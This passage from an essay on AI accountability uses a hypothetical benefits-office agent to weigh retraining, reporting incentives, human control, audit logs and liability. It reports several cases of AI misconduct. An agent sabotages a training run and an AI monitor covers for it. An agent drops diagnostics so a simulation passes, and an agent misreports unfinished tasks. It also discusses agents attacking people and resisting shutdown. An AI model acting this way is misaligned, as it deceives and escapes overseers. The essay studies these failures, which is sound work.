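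The same difference also weakens the comparison in another way. A company can respond to a moral objection because its directors understand the objection, and a fine affects it because shareholders mind losing money. List replies that conversability could work differently in a machine. That may be so, but the conversability of companies is no evidence that any particular AI system is conversable.

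A 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Suppose the benefits agent had this status and a fund of 100,000 euros. The family could get its money back from the fund, but any pressure to improve the agent would fall on whoever had to refill the fund.

List himself warns against declaring a machine responsible just because nobody else is. A hurricane isn't blameworthy even when it does enormous damage for which few people are to blame. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility for them.

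*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies to List that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer of liability fills a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. That seems right, because a contract that settles who pays the family cannot put the developer at fault, just as Champagne and Tonkens's commander does not become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame.

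### Whether retraining holds a system to account

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real problem from the scientists. A scientist considering this would know it could damage her career. The agent may predict that the change will hide the problem, but it has no career to protect. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" because the system selects the action while the consequences fall on people and institutions.

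Engineers can retrain the agent afterwards, but DeBardeleben classifies this as engineering feedback rather than a sanction. Retraining only changes the system, while a sanction changes the future of the person who acted, and knowing about it in advance affects her decision.

The missing deterrent cannot be the only difference, though. Training also affects decisions in advance, because a model trained not to drop diagnostics is less likely to drop one. A scientist brought up so well that cheating never occurs to her needs no deterrent, but if she did cheat, her laboratory would still hold her accountable by asking her to explain herself, judging her answer and perhaps dismissing her. Retraining the benefits agent does not give the family an explanation.

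In Kun's view, explanation, judgement and sanction should lead to a further step, updating the AI system, for example by retraining it. He thinks the aim of accountability is better future behaviour. On this account, the developer can be accountable for whether it retrains the agent, but retraining alone does not make the agent accountable.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some failures of accountability are constitutive, meaning that no effort can overcome them unless the arrangement of people, systems and institutions changes. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven "sociotechnical") and identified 20 conditions that prevent accountability. One is that an AI system cannot understand or experience punishment. They turned the conditions into questions, applied them to OpenClaw using public documents, and found 17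 of the 20.

The interviews are better evidence of what professionals think than of what AI systems can do. In eight passages, interviewees assert that nobody can sanction an AI system but do not say what legal or moral status it lacks. One engineering manager said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The researchers had collected the interviews for a broader project and call OpenClaw the most autonomous publicly documented agentic system, so a high count is not surprising.

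They also think most of the 20 conditions can be removed, in principle. For over a week, nobody could identify the operator of the agent that attacked the maintainer, but a rule requiring people to register their agents could have given the maintainer someone to contact. The exception is the lack of moral capacities, which Nguyen and colleagues say better engineering cannot fix. List treats this as an empirical question about each system, and the interviews do not settle which view is right. If an AI system lacks these capacities, Nguyen and colleagues think governments can only place the burden elsewhere, for instance by making people liable regardless of fault, or restrict where such systems operate.

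### Making a system report without blaming it

The supervisor needs to know about the agent's doubts whether or not anyone can fairly blame the agent for withholding them. If the agent can have a duty to disclose them only if it understands why she needs to know and would be at fault for staying silent, it probably has no such duty. But the office can still make reporting a requirement of the agent's role, such as flagging every file with a low confidence score, and check whether the agent meets it. The moral duty then belongs to the people who must build the flag and make sure it works.

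Since models' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, the requirement should cover things that others can check. The simulation agent does not need insight into its own network to report that it removed a diagnostic. The benefits agent could list the documents it opened and the line on the payslip it relied on.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box", which List presents as a strategy in addition to designing AI systems to behave morally. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record what a system's sensors detect and relevant facts about its internal state. Investigators could use the recording to find out why the family lost its payment, but the black box would not have alerted the supervisor in time.

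A second AI system could monitor the first for problems as it runs, but it may not report what it finds. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

The office must also decide what to do when the agent does not report. Kun holds that accountability requires sanctions. His oldest example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons use force against a king who would not correct an abuse. Other sanctions are much milder. When researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants, the only sanction was publication of the results, and the company had 30 days to fix any problems first. Publication puts pressure on a company because it needs clients, so it would not work on an agent that has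 no reputation to protect.

Kun mentions the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view, on which accountability includes sanctions only for failing to answer or answering inadequately. Following this idea, the benefits office could refuse to stop a payment unless the agent's recommendation included both a confidence score and a payslip line. The family would then keep its payment until somebody had checked the case. This would be more a safeguard than a punishment, since the refusal would not harm the agent. It would not make the agent accountable on Kun's definition, although the developer would be accountable if it lost its fee for every incomplete recommendation and had to explain the failures.

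Penalties in training can easily make reporting worse. Suppose the developer deducts 10 points for every mistake somebody finds, and the agent is wrong on four in ten files that are as doubtful as this family's. If the agent flags such a file, the supervisor opens it and finds any mistake, so the expected deduction is 4 points. If it doesn't, and the office audits one unflagged file in 20, the expected deduction is 0.2 points. Training on this score would discourage the agent from flagging doubtful files.

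The developer could instead deduct 1 point for each flag, 100 points for each mistake that an audit finds in an unflagged file, and nothing for mistakes in flagged files. On a file as doubtful as the family's, the agent would then lose 1 point if it flagged the file and 2 points on average if it didn't. It would lose the fewest points on average by flagging every file with more than a 20 per cent chance of a mistake. If that comes to 30 files a day, the supervisor needs three hours to read them properly and has 67 seconds for each of the others.

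Making the agent care about punishment could undo this. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. An agent that feared retraining would have a reason to hide its doubtful files, so the fear that made it easier to punish could also leave its overseer less informed.

### Whether blaming the system protects people

People who blame an AI system may stop looking for the people behind it. The OpenClaw agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites. While its operator remained unknown, the agent was the only party anyone could see. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Those comments appeared mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's own blog.

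DeBardeleben similarly objects to saying that OpenAI's model "went rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. On the evidence he had, the system was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Calling the model rogue suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model, and draws attention away from those decisions.

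List replies that holding an AI system responsible need not excuse anyone. People can still be responsible because they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. In the benefits office, the manager authorised the agent and the developer's engineers designed it. The supervisor operated it, though she may not have done so knowingly in the relevant sense. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organised group's responsibility does not reduce to its members' responsibility. If the same holds for an AI system, its responsibility would add to the responsibility of the people involved, much as Kiener thinks that one person's share does not shrink because others are responsible too.

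The reply shows that one can consistently blame both the agent and the people, but an investigator may still blame only the agent. For example, an office with one afternoon to review the family's complaint may write "agent error" and close the file without asking about the quota.

Whether to blame the agent also depends on what the office would gain by it. Blaming the ferry company would have added a party that could pay victims and change its procedures. The benefits agent has no money, and it cannot lower the supervisor's quota or add a warning to her screen. It is useful for an incident report to include that the agent misread back pay as salary, because readers need to know what went wrong. Blaming the agent as well would not help the family, and it might persuade the manager that the matter is closed.

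## Dividing responsibility among overseers, deployers and developers

If blaming the agent does nothing for the family, someone has to work out what each person behind it is responsible for. An engineer trained the agent mostly on steady salaries because most claimants have one. A designer left the confidence score off the screen to keep it uncluttered. The manager set a quota of 300 because the developer had told him that the agent was right 95 per cent of the time, and the supervisor kept to the quota. Each of them could defend their decision, but together these decisions left a family without its income.

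The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to what a government does that it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. Porter and colleagues regard AI as a worse case of this problem. One reason is that the people involved work for different organisations, which do not see each other's files, so the designer did not know about the quota and the manager did not know about the confidence score.

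### Four rules for dividing responsibility

One could divide responsibility by who knew about the danger, who had control, who benefited, or who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The table applies each rule to the three versions of the family's case.

| Rule | The agent's low confidence score was not on the screen | The developer never sent its test report | The employer's payroll program paid the father twice |
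|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody knew about this file, but the designer knew that the score existed | The developer | Nobody |
| Control | The supervisor over this stop, the manager over her time, the designer over the screen | The same people, and whoever could have sent the report | The employer over its program; the supervisor could override but had no reason to |
| Benefit | The office and the developer | The office and the developer | The office and the developer |
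| Cheapest prevention | The developer, by adding a field to the screen | The developer, by sending an email | Probably the employer, by testing its program |

Dividing responsibility by knowledge suits blame, because the epistemic condition makes blame depend on what a person knew. But it also gives people a reason to avoid learning about problems. A developer that never tested its agent on lump sums would not know about the errors and so would bear no responsibility for them. Holding the developer responsible for what it should have known closes this loophole, but then somebody has to decide which tests it should have run.

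Who had the most control depends on the outcome being considered. The supervisor had the most control over this family's payment, while the manager had the most control over how many families lost theirs.

The benefit rule is the only one of the four that can assign responsibility within the office when nobody knew about the payroll fault. Reading every file properly would take almost four supervisors, so the agent saves the office nearly three salaries, and the developer earns a fee. The supervisor gets the same wage either way. It seems fair that whoever keeps the savings should also cover the losses that come with them. But benefiting from a system does not make anyone careless, so the rule helps decide who should pay but is a poor guide to who is to blame.

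The legal scholar Guido Calabresi defended the fourth rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, because that party will then prevent every accident that costs less to prevent than to pay for.

Suppose an hour of the supervisor's time costs 30 euros and a wrongful stop costs a family 900 euros. Reading all of the day's 100 stops would take ten hours and reduce the wrongful ones from five to one, at 75 euros for each family spared. Reading only the 20 stops that involve lump sums would take two hours and catch about two mistakes, at 30 euros each. The developer could retrain the agent for 60,000 euros. If 50 offices use it, each with about 2.4 such mistakes a day, and retraining halves them, the developer prevents 15,000 wrongful stops in a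 year of 250 working days, at 4 euros each. That makes the developer the cheapest avoider. If only one office used the agent, retraining would cost 200 euros for each stop prevented, and the office should read the 20 files instead.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. This version works well when one party knows more than another. The developer can make the comparison, while the office would need the developer's test results to do so. A developer that has to pay for errors whether or not it knows about them also has a reason to look for them.

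Making the cheapest avoider bear the loss can be unfair. The family might have been the cheapest avoider, since a phone call about back pay costs almost nothing, but leaving it with the loss for that reason would be unjust because nobody had told it that the agent might misread the payslip. The rule is also a poor guide to blame, since a company can be the cheapest avoider of a harm it had no reason to expect. Blame should depend mainly on knowledge and control, while benefit and the cost of prevention are better grounds for deciding who should pay.

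### A duty to make one's own work safe

Van den Hoven did not want people who depend on a computer system to escape responsibility just because they were epistemically enslaved to it, so he proposed a duty concerning the conditions they work in. He started from the philosopher Robert Goodin's account, in which a person with a task has a duty to bring about the result and to do no harm in the process. A person with a meta-task responsibility must also ensure that conditions allow her to do both.

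If the supervisor has this duty, "I had 96 seconds" is at best a partial excuse, because she was supposed to make sure she had enough time to do the job without harming anyone.

Rooksby thinks this may be reasonable for someone who works alone. Her example is a man who takes a bus to the butcher every Saturday to buy meat for his dog. He has to keep his Saturdays free and know which bus to catch. If his plan depends on the shop having chopped chicken livers, he may also have to make sure it does, though Rooksby would require only reasonable steps.

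In an organisation, other people are responsible for most of the conditions that one person's work depends on. To check these conditions herself, the supervisor would have to check the agent, the manager's figures and the IT department's work, and each of her colleagues would have to do the same. Rooksby argues that the duty to check belongs first to the group, which can appoint managers or monitors or commission an independent assessment. If one member fails to do his part, the others together have to make up for it, but no particular member has to until the group decides who will.

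She adds that junior staff would often be unable to fulfil the duty. Even a system's designers cannot guarantee that it has no errors, so the supervisor would have to hire an expert whose work she could not assess. The information on the supervisor's screen also comes partly from computers and partly from people, and she may be unable to tell which is which. She could then be responsible for detecting mistakes, or even lies, by her superiors.

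If the duty belongs to the group, there may be no obvious person to answer for a disaster. Rooksby concedes this and calls it "a different sort of problem", but a family looking for someone to complain to may not see the difference. She also acknowledges that her argument works best for a group of equals who decide together how to organise their work. But in the benefits office, the manager set the quota on his own, so the duty to find out whether anyone can meet it safely should be his.

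That leaves the supervisor with a smaller duty, to tell her manager when she cannot do the job safely. Rooksby points out that most employees are not always under time pressure, so they can use quieter hours to notice oddities in the system and report them. She recommends giving them time and training for this, and reporting channels such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints centre. A supervisor who writes "I can read 80 files a day and you have given me 300" has done most of what anyone could reasonably ask of her, and her manager can no longer say that he did not know about the problem.

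### Meaningful human control

A manager who accepts this duty needs a way to tell whether anyone has the agent under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons.

Under the tracking condition, a system must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, meaning that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. If the office raises the income limit from 2,000 to 2,200 euros a month and the agent stops fewer payments as a result, the agent tracks that reason. The office also wants to keep paying families who still qualify, and the agent fails to track this reason whenever it treats back pay as salary. The office could test for this failure by running the agent on 200 pairs of files that differ only in whether some extra money is salary or back pay.

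A system can track narrow reasons well and broad ones badly. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way perfectly but drives as if its owner wanted to arrive quickly, when she wanted above all to arrive safely. They also address Veluwenkamp's question of whose reasons should count. If a manager cares only about cutting spending, an agent that stops every doubtful payment tracks his reasons very well, but nobody should call that meaningful control. Veluwenkamp therefore held that the system must track reasons that really count in favour of an action. But such reasons may apply to everyone, in which case tracking them does not show who is in control. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons come from a person's role. Because he runs a benefits office, the manager ought to protect families who qualify for benefits, whatever he cares about.

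The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The benefits office probably doesn't meet this condition. The supervisor knows what losing a payment does to a family but not where the agent goes wrong. The developer's engineers know that, but they have never heard of the quota. Their knowledge would be enough if one person had all of it, and the office could arrange this by giving the manager the test report and the training to understand it.

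### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues use these ideas to propose a different kind of oversight. They imagine the head of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every action would take up the time the agent was meant to save, while checking only the totals afterwards might reveal problems too late. Over a week, the agent declines many meeting requests, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary, so no single refusal would have struck her as wrong. But the refusals fall disproportionately on her own students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

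They conclude that she should set limits and give reasons before the agent starts, in a document they call a normative agenda. It covers what the agent is to achieve, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision to a person. She then inspects the records of what it did and revises the agenda. She also learns what she wants this way, since she may not have thought to write down that students come first until she saw the refusals.

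A manager who delegates work to a human employee can leave many of the reasons behind it unsaid, because the employee has years of professional training and the manager can ask whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither can be relied on with an AI agent, so the manager has to spell the reasons out.

An agenda for the benefits agent might state that the agent's purpose is to keep paying everyone who qualifies, and that wrongly stopping payments is worse than wrongly continuing them. It might also bar the agent from recommending a stop based on a single payslip and require it to send every file with a lump sum to a person. Each month, someone would sort the stopped payments by type of income and look for groups with many successful appeals.

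This works only if the agenda expresses reasons as well as rules, a person can read the records, and revisions change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues would postpone deploying any high-risk agent that cannot meet these requirements. They cite a study of live agents that found 11 kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. An inspector should therefore take her records from the payment database, not from the agent's summaries.

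Who answers for a harm depends on what went wrong.

| Case | How it could arise in the benefits office | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable limits, but harm all the same | The agenda covered lump sums and someone inspected the records, but the payroll fault got through | The person who set the limits, without being to blame |
| Negligent limits, inspection or revision | Nobody wrote a limit for irregular income, or nobody read the records that showed the errors | The person who set the limits, who may also be to blame |
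| Failure of the system's design | The agenda required the agent to send lump sums to a person, and it recommended stops anyway | The developer |

The first row is an example of strict moral answerability. In the benefits office, the manager would write the agenda, so he would be answerable in the first two cases. This improves on the present arrangement, in which the family's questions go to the supervisor because she clicked.

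The office and the developer will often disagree about whether the limits or the design failed. If the agenda says "take care with irregular income", the developer can call this too vague for any system to follow, and the office can reply that a competent system would have understood it. They would have less to argue about with an instruction like "send every payslip with a lump sum to a person", because anybody could check whether the agent followed it.

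A manager could also adopt an agenda just for show, copying it from the developer's brochure and signing an inspection form every Friday without opening a record. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal cannot prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to spot. An auditor could start by checking how often the agenda has been revised. If a new system has handled 300 files a day for a year and nobody has revised its agenda, probably nobody has been reading the records.

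The proposal has a more serious gap when several people set the limits. Baum and colleagues restrict it to cases with a single person in charge, which excludes shared oversight and oversight by an institution. In a real benefits office, a ministry sets the income rules, a legal department adds conditions, the developer supplies default settings and the manager fills in the rest. The table helps only once somebody has decided which of them counts as the author of the limits, so the problem of many hands returns when the limits are written.

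### What to log and what to judge

Whoever divides responsibility afterwards needs evidence of how careful each person was. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström worked out what evidence an employer should use if they cannot see how hard an employee works. Under his informativeness principle, pay should depend on a signal if and only if it adds information about what the employee did that the employer's other signals don't provide. An office can apply the same reasoning when it judges its staff.

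Suppose that most of an office's wrongful stops come from faults like the payroll one, which reading the file would not reveal. A careful supervisor's stops are then wrongful 4 per cent of the time and a careless one's 5 per cent. The manager starts with even odds that a given supervisor is careless. He learns that one of her stops was wrongful, so the chance that she is careless becomes

5 / (5 + 4) = 56 per cent.

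He has learned almost nothing about her. Now suppose that a careful supervisor leaves 10 per cent of files unopened and a careless one 80 per cent. If he picks one of her files at random and the log shows that she never opened it, the chance becomes

80 / (80 + 10) = 89 per cent.

The unopened file is much better evidence, even if the stop was correct and no family complained.

Once the manager has the log, he may learn nothing more about the supervisor's care from the wrongful stop. The figures fit an office in which, whoever the supervisor is, 3.9 per cent of stops are wrongful when she opens the file and 5.3 per cent when she does not. In such an office, if he already knows that she left the file unopened, then by Holmström's principle the wrongful stop should not affect how he judges her.

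A manager can learn something about a supervisor's care from a large number of results. Over 2,000 stops, a careful supervisor would have about 80 wrongful ones and a careless one about 100. But these totals typically vary by nine or ten through chance alone, so a manager who used 90 as the cutoff would misjudge about one supervisor in seven. He would also have to know which stops were wrongful, including those that nobody appealed. If he instead checked the log for ten random files and used five unopened files as the cutoff, he would misjudge fewer than one supervisor in a hundred.

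The log is good evidence of carelessness only if a careful supervisor would have had time to open the file. With a quota of 300 files and time to read only 80 properly, even a careful supervisor may leave 73 per cent unopened. An unopened file then raises the chance that a supervisor is careless only from 50 to 52 per cent. A manager who sets an impossible quota also loses his best way to tell careful supervisors from careless ones.

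The evidence also becomes less reliable once people know it is being used. A supervisor whose bonus depends on opening files can open each one and close it without reading it. It is harder to fake an answer to a question that requires reading the file, such as which line of the payslip shows the father's regular wage.

The benefits office should therefore log which files the supervisor opened and for how long, which recommendations she overrode, and any warning she gave about the quota. It should also log the manager's decisions about staffing and audits, and how he responded to her warnings. The office's contract with the developer could require it to keep a dated list of its tests and of the customers who received the results. The agent's log should contain the documents it used, the payslip line it relied on and its confidence score. The office can then judge people by what they did with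 the time and information they had. Whether a stop was wrongful matters instead for deciding whether to repay the family.

Each party also has a motive to edit its part of the record. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an audit system for groups of agents and the people who supervise them. Senders sign each message and cite the messages it responds to, and the system seals the record at intervals so that later changes can be detected. A party that deletes its messages makes the verdict less certain but cannot get a clean acquittal. The verdict covers duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it could include a finding that the supervisor broke a duty by leaving a file unopened, but that opening it would have made no difference, as with the payroll fault.

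Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best existing methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. Their own system works only for influence that passes through the record, so an auditor would not find an instruction to hurry up that the manager gave the supervisor in the corridor.

### A proof that responsibility cannot be divided

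In April 2026, two researchers claimed to have proved that for some systems no satisfactory division exists, however good the records. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give everyone involved, AI agents included, a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome have a share.
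2. **Foreseeability Bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew at the time.
3. **Non-Vacuity.** At least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to exactly one.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. The benefits office would have such a loop if the agent adjusted its recommendations during the day in response to the supervisor's overrides. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between zero and one. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its human overseer would not approve, and the second is how much of the agent's beliefs the overseer cannot infer. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the agent's autonomy is 0.72.

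From there the proof is short. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first axiom only they can have a share. The more autonomous the agent, the less anybody in the loop can foresee, and Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a limit of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 for each member. By the second axiom, the supervisor and the agent can then have at most 0.56 between them. By the fourth they must have 1, which is impossible, and 44 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In general, the axioms conflict whenever

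autonomy > 1 − 1 / (number of members in the smallest loop),

where the autonomy is that of the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. In one of the paper's invented examples, a trading firm with a loop of three is just below the threshold at 0.621. If its agents' autonomy rose to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility would be left over. Simulations of 3,000 random systems agree with the theorem, but as Tibebu and Shemtaga say, these only test the model's internal consistency.

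The theorem applies only when there is a feedback loop. It does not cover an agent that recommends stops but never sees what the supervisor does with those recommendations, however autonomous the agent is.

Even where there is a loop, no institution has to accept all four axioms. The second is very hard to believe. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The chance of death was one in six, so under the second axiom the man could have at most a sixth of the responsibility, and the other five-sixths would belong to nobody. The axioms therefore conflict even with one person and no AI system. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule out such conflicts below their threshold only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one.

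The second and fourth axioms also suit different kinds of responsibility. Blame depends partly on foresight, but it need not add up to a fixed total. If a payroll program fails in a way that nobody could have expected, there may be less blame to assign. Shares of compensation should add up to one, but the law can make a polluter pay for damage it could not have foreseen, so foresight need not limit those shares. Kiener denies that answerability comes in shares, and the degrees of responsibility that Du and Chen calculate need not add up to one.

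The proof also wrongly treats people outside the loop as having no effect on the outcome, on the assumption that nothing they do changes how the members respond to one another. The manager can change what the supervisor does by changing her quota, and the developer can retrain the agent, so both affect the family's loss even if they never handle a file.

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider some weaker axioms. If the shares need only add up to some figure below one, the threshold rises. If it is enough for the group as a whole to have affected the outcome, the impossibility disappears. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups of contributors instead of individuals.

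They say that no amount of transparency or auditing can remove the conflict at a fixed level of autonomy. This follows from their definition of autonomy, which falls as the supervisor learns more about what the agent believes. On their model, then, better information can bring autonomy below the threshold and restore a division of responsibility that satisfies all four axioms.

One piece of practical advice still holds despite these objections. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend designing systems so that agents do not adapt to their reviewers within the same round of decisions, since a supervisor in a fast feedback loop may be unable to predict the effects of her overrides. The office could collect a month of overrides, have someone check them, and only then let the developer use them for training.

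### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The benefits office and the developer would have less to dispute if an independent party had already seen the developer's tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

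According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. A number of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

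Anthropic's later arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is much stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and accepting no funding from it. The payments to Accenture seem to conflict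 with this requirement.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

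These terms matter because they determine how much a reader can learn from a favourable report. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's safeguards have a serious fault. Evaluators who can look anywhere and publish freely report a fault 70 per cent of the time when one exists and 5 per cent of the time when none does. If they report nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 24 per cent. Now suppose the company limits their access and blocks some of their findings, so that only 20 per cent of real faults become public. If the evaluators report nothing, the chance of a fault then falls only to 46 per cent. Apollo's right to say what it could not confirm helps here, because readers can at least tell a clean result from a missing one.

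Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who have heard only the employees' version may tell evaluators less.

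A handful of people may also be unable to keep up with a large AI company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just reading what the company produces. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but Krell replies that those inspectors work in teams and rely on decades of established procedure. He objects to the number of evaluators rather than the idea, and Anthropic could meet his objection by admitting more.

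More evaluators would not solve the scientific problem of getting reliable test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results predict much about how a model behaves outside the settings where it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

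Embedded evaluators are therefore most useful when other people hold the missing information. An evaluator with access to the developer's files could quickly find the report on lump sums. Information held by the system is harder to reach, although Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models. If neither people nor the system have the information, there is no document to find, and evaluators can help only by designing a test that nobody had thought of.

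Evaluators' findings also have to reach the people who need them. An evaluator looking for models that deceive their developers has little reason to open a folder about payslips, and if he did, he might not know that a benefits office was waiting for the information. He can publish what he finds, but unless a statute requires the audit, he cannot make the company act on his findings or stop it from ending the arrangement.

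The office can do some of this work itself. If the true error rate is about 5 per cent, a clerk who checked 400 randomly chosen stops would usually estimate it to within about two percentage points. At six minutes a file, the check would take 40 hours, so for one week's wages the manager would know how often the agent wrongly stops a payment. If the clerk also sorted the errors by type of income, the manager would probably learn about the lump sums as well.

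## How the law treats what no one could see

If the family goes to court, it will usually have to prove what went wrong. But unlike the manager, it cannot pay a clerk to read 400 files to find out how often the agent is wrong.

The family may get its benefit back without proving anything about the agent. On appeal, an official can compare the payslip with the income limit and restore the payments, whether or not anybody was careless. But appeals take time. Suppose the family falls behind on its rent and loses its flat while it waits. The office pays the missing 900 euros, which does not cover the cost of moving, and the family sues for the rest.

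### What the family would have to prove

The family's most obvious claim is for negligence. They would have to prove that someone who owed them a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. Many legal systems also restrict claims for purely financial loss and claims against public bodies, but the family would have trouble even without those limits.

If the office keeps a log, the family can show that the supervisor never opened the file. She will answer that nobody could have read it properly in 96 seconds. Courts may hear this answer often. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. If the supervisor took all the care her quota allowed,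 the family has to show instead that the manager was careless in setting the quota.

A claim against the developer is harder. The family must say which tests a careful developer would have run and show that those tests would have prevented this stop. The best evidence of carelessness is a test report that the family doesn't know exists. An expert could investigate the cause by retraining the agent and running the file again, but the family has no expert and no access to the agent.

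Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The family would then only have to prove that the supervisor was careless. But if the quota excuses her, she has done nothing wrong that the office would be liable for. An office that gives its staff an impossible job is therefore safer from this kind of claim, and the family has to go back to proving that the office itself was negligent.

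The family cannot get around this by treating the AI agent as the careless employee. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The office therefore cannot disown the agent as if it were a disobedient clerk. The firm's summary of the law, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is too strong for negligence, which still requires somebody to have been careless.

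Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the damage the defect causes, even if the maker was careful. The family would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused its loss. A legislature could go further and reverse the burden of proof. Once the family showed that the agent's recommendation led to its loss, the developer would have to prove that it took care or that care would have made no difference.

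| Rule | Who pays | What the family must prove | Who loses if nobody can find out what went wrong inside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness, and that it caused the loss | The family, unless it can prove carelessness without looking inside |
| Vicarious liability | The office | That the supervisor was careless in her work, and that this caused the loss | The family, unless the unopened file is proof enough |
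| Strict product liability | The developer | That the agent was defective, and that the defect caused the loss | The family, unless the output is proof enough |
| Negligence with a reversed burden | The developer | That the agent's recommendation led to the loss | The developer, unless it can prove that it took care |

None of these rules would make the developer pay for the loss from the payroll fault. The agent read the wage records correctly, so it was not defective, and the developer could show that no amount of care it took would have prevented the loss. The defective product was the employer's payroll program, and the family's best claim might be against the company that made it.

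### The European Union's new rules on defective products

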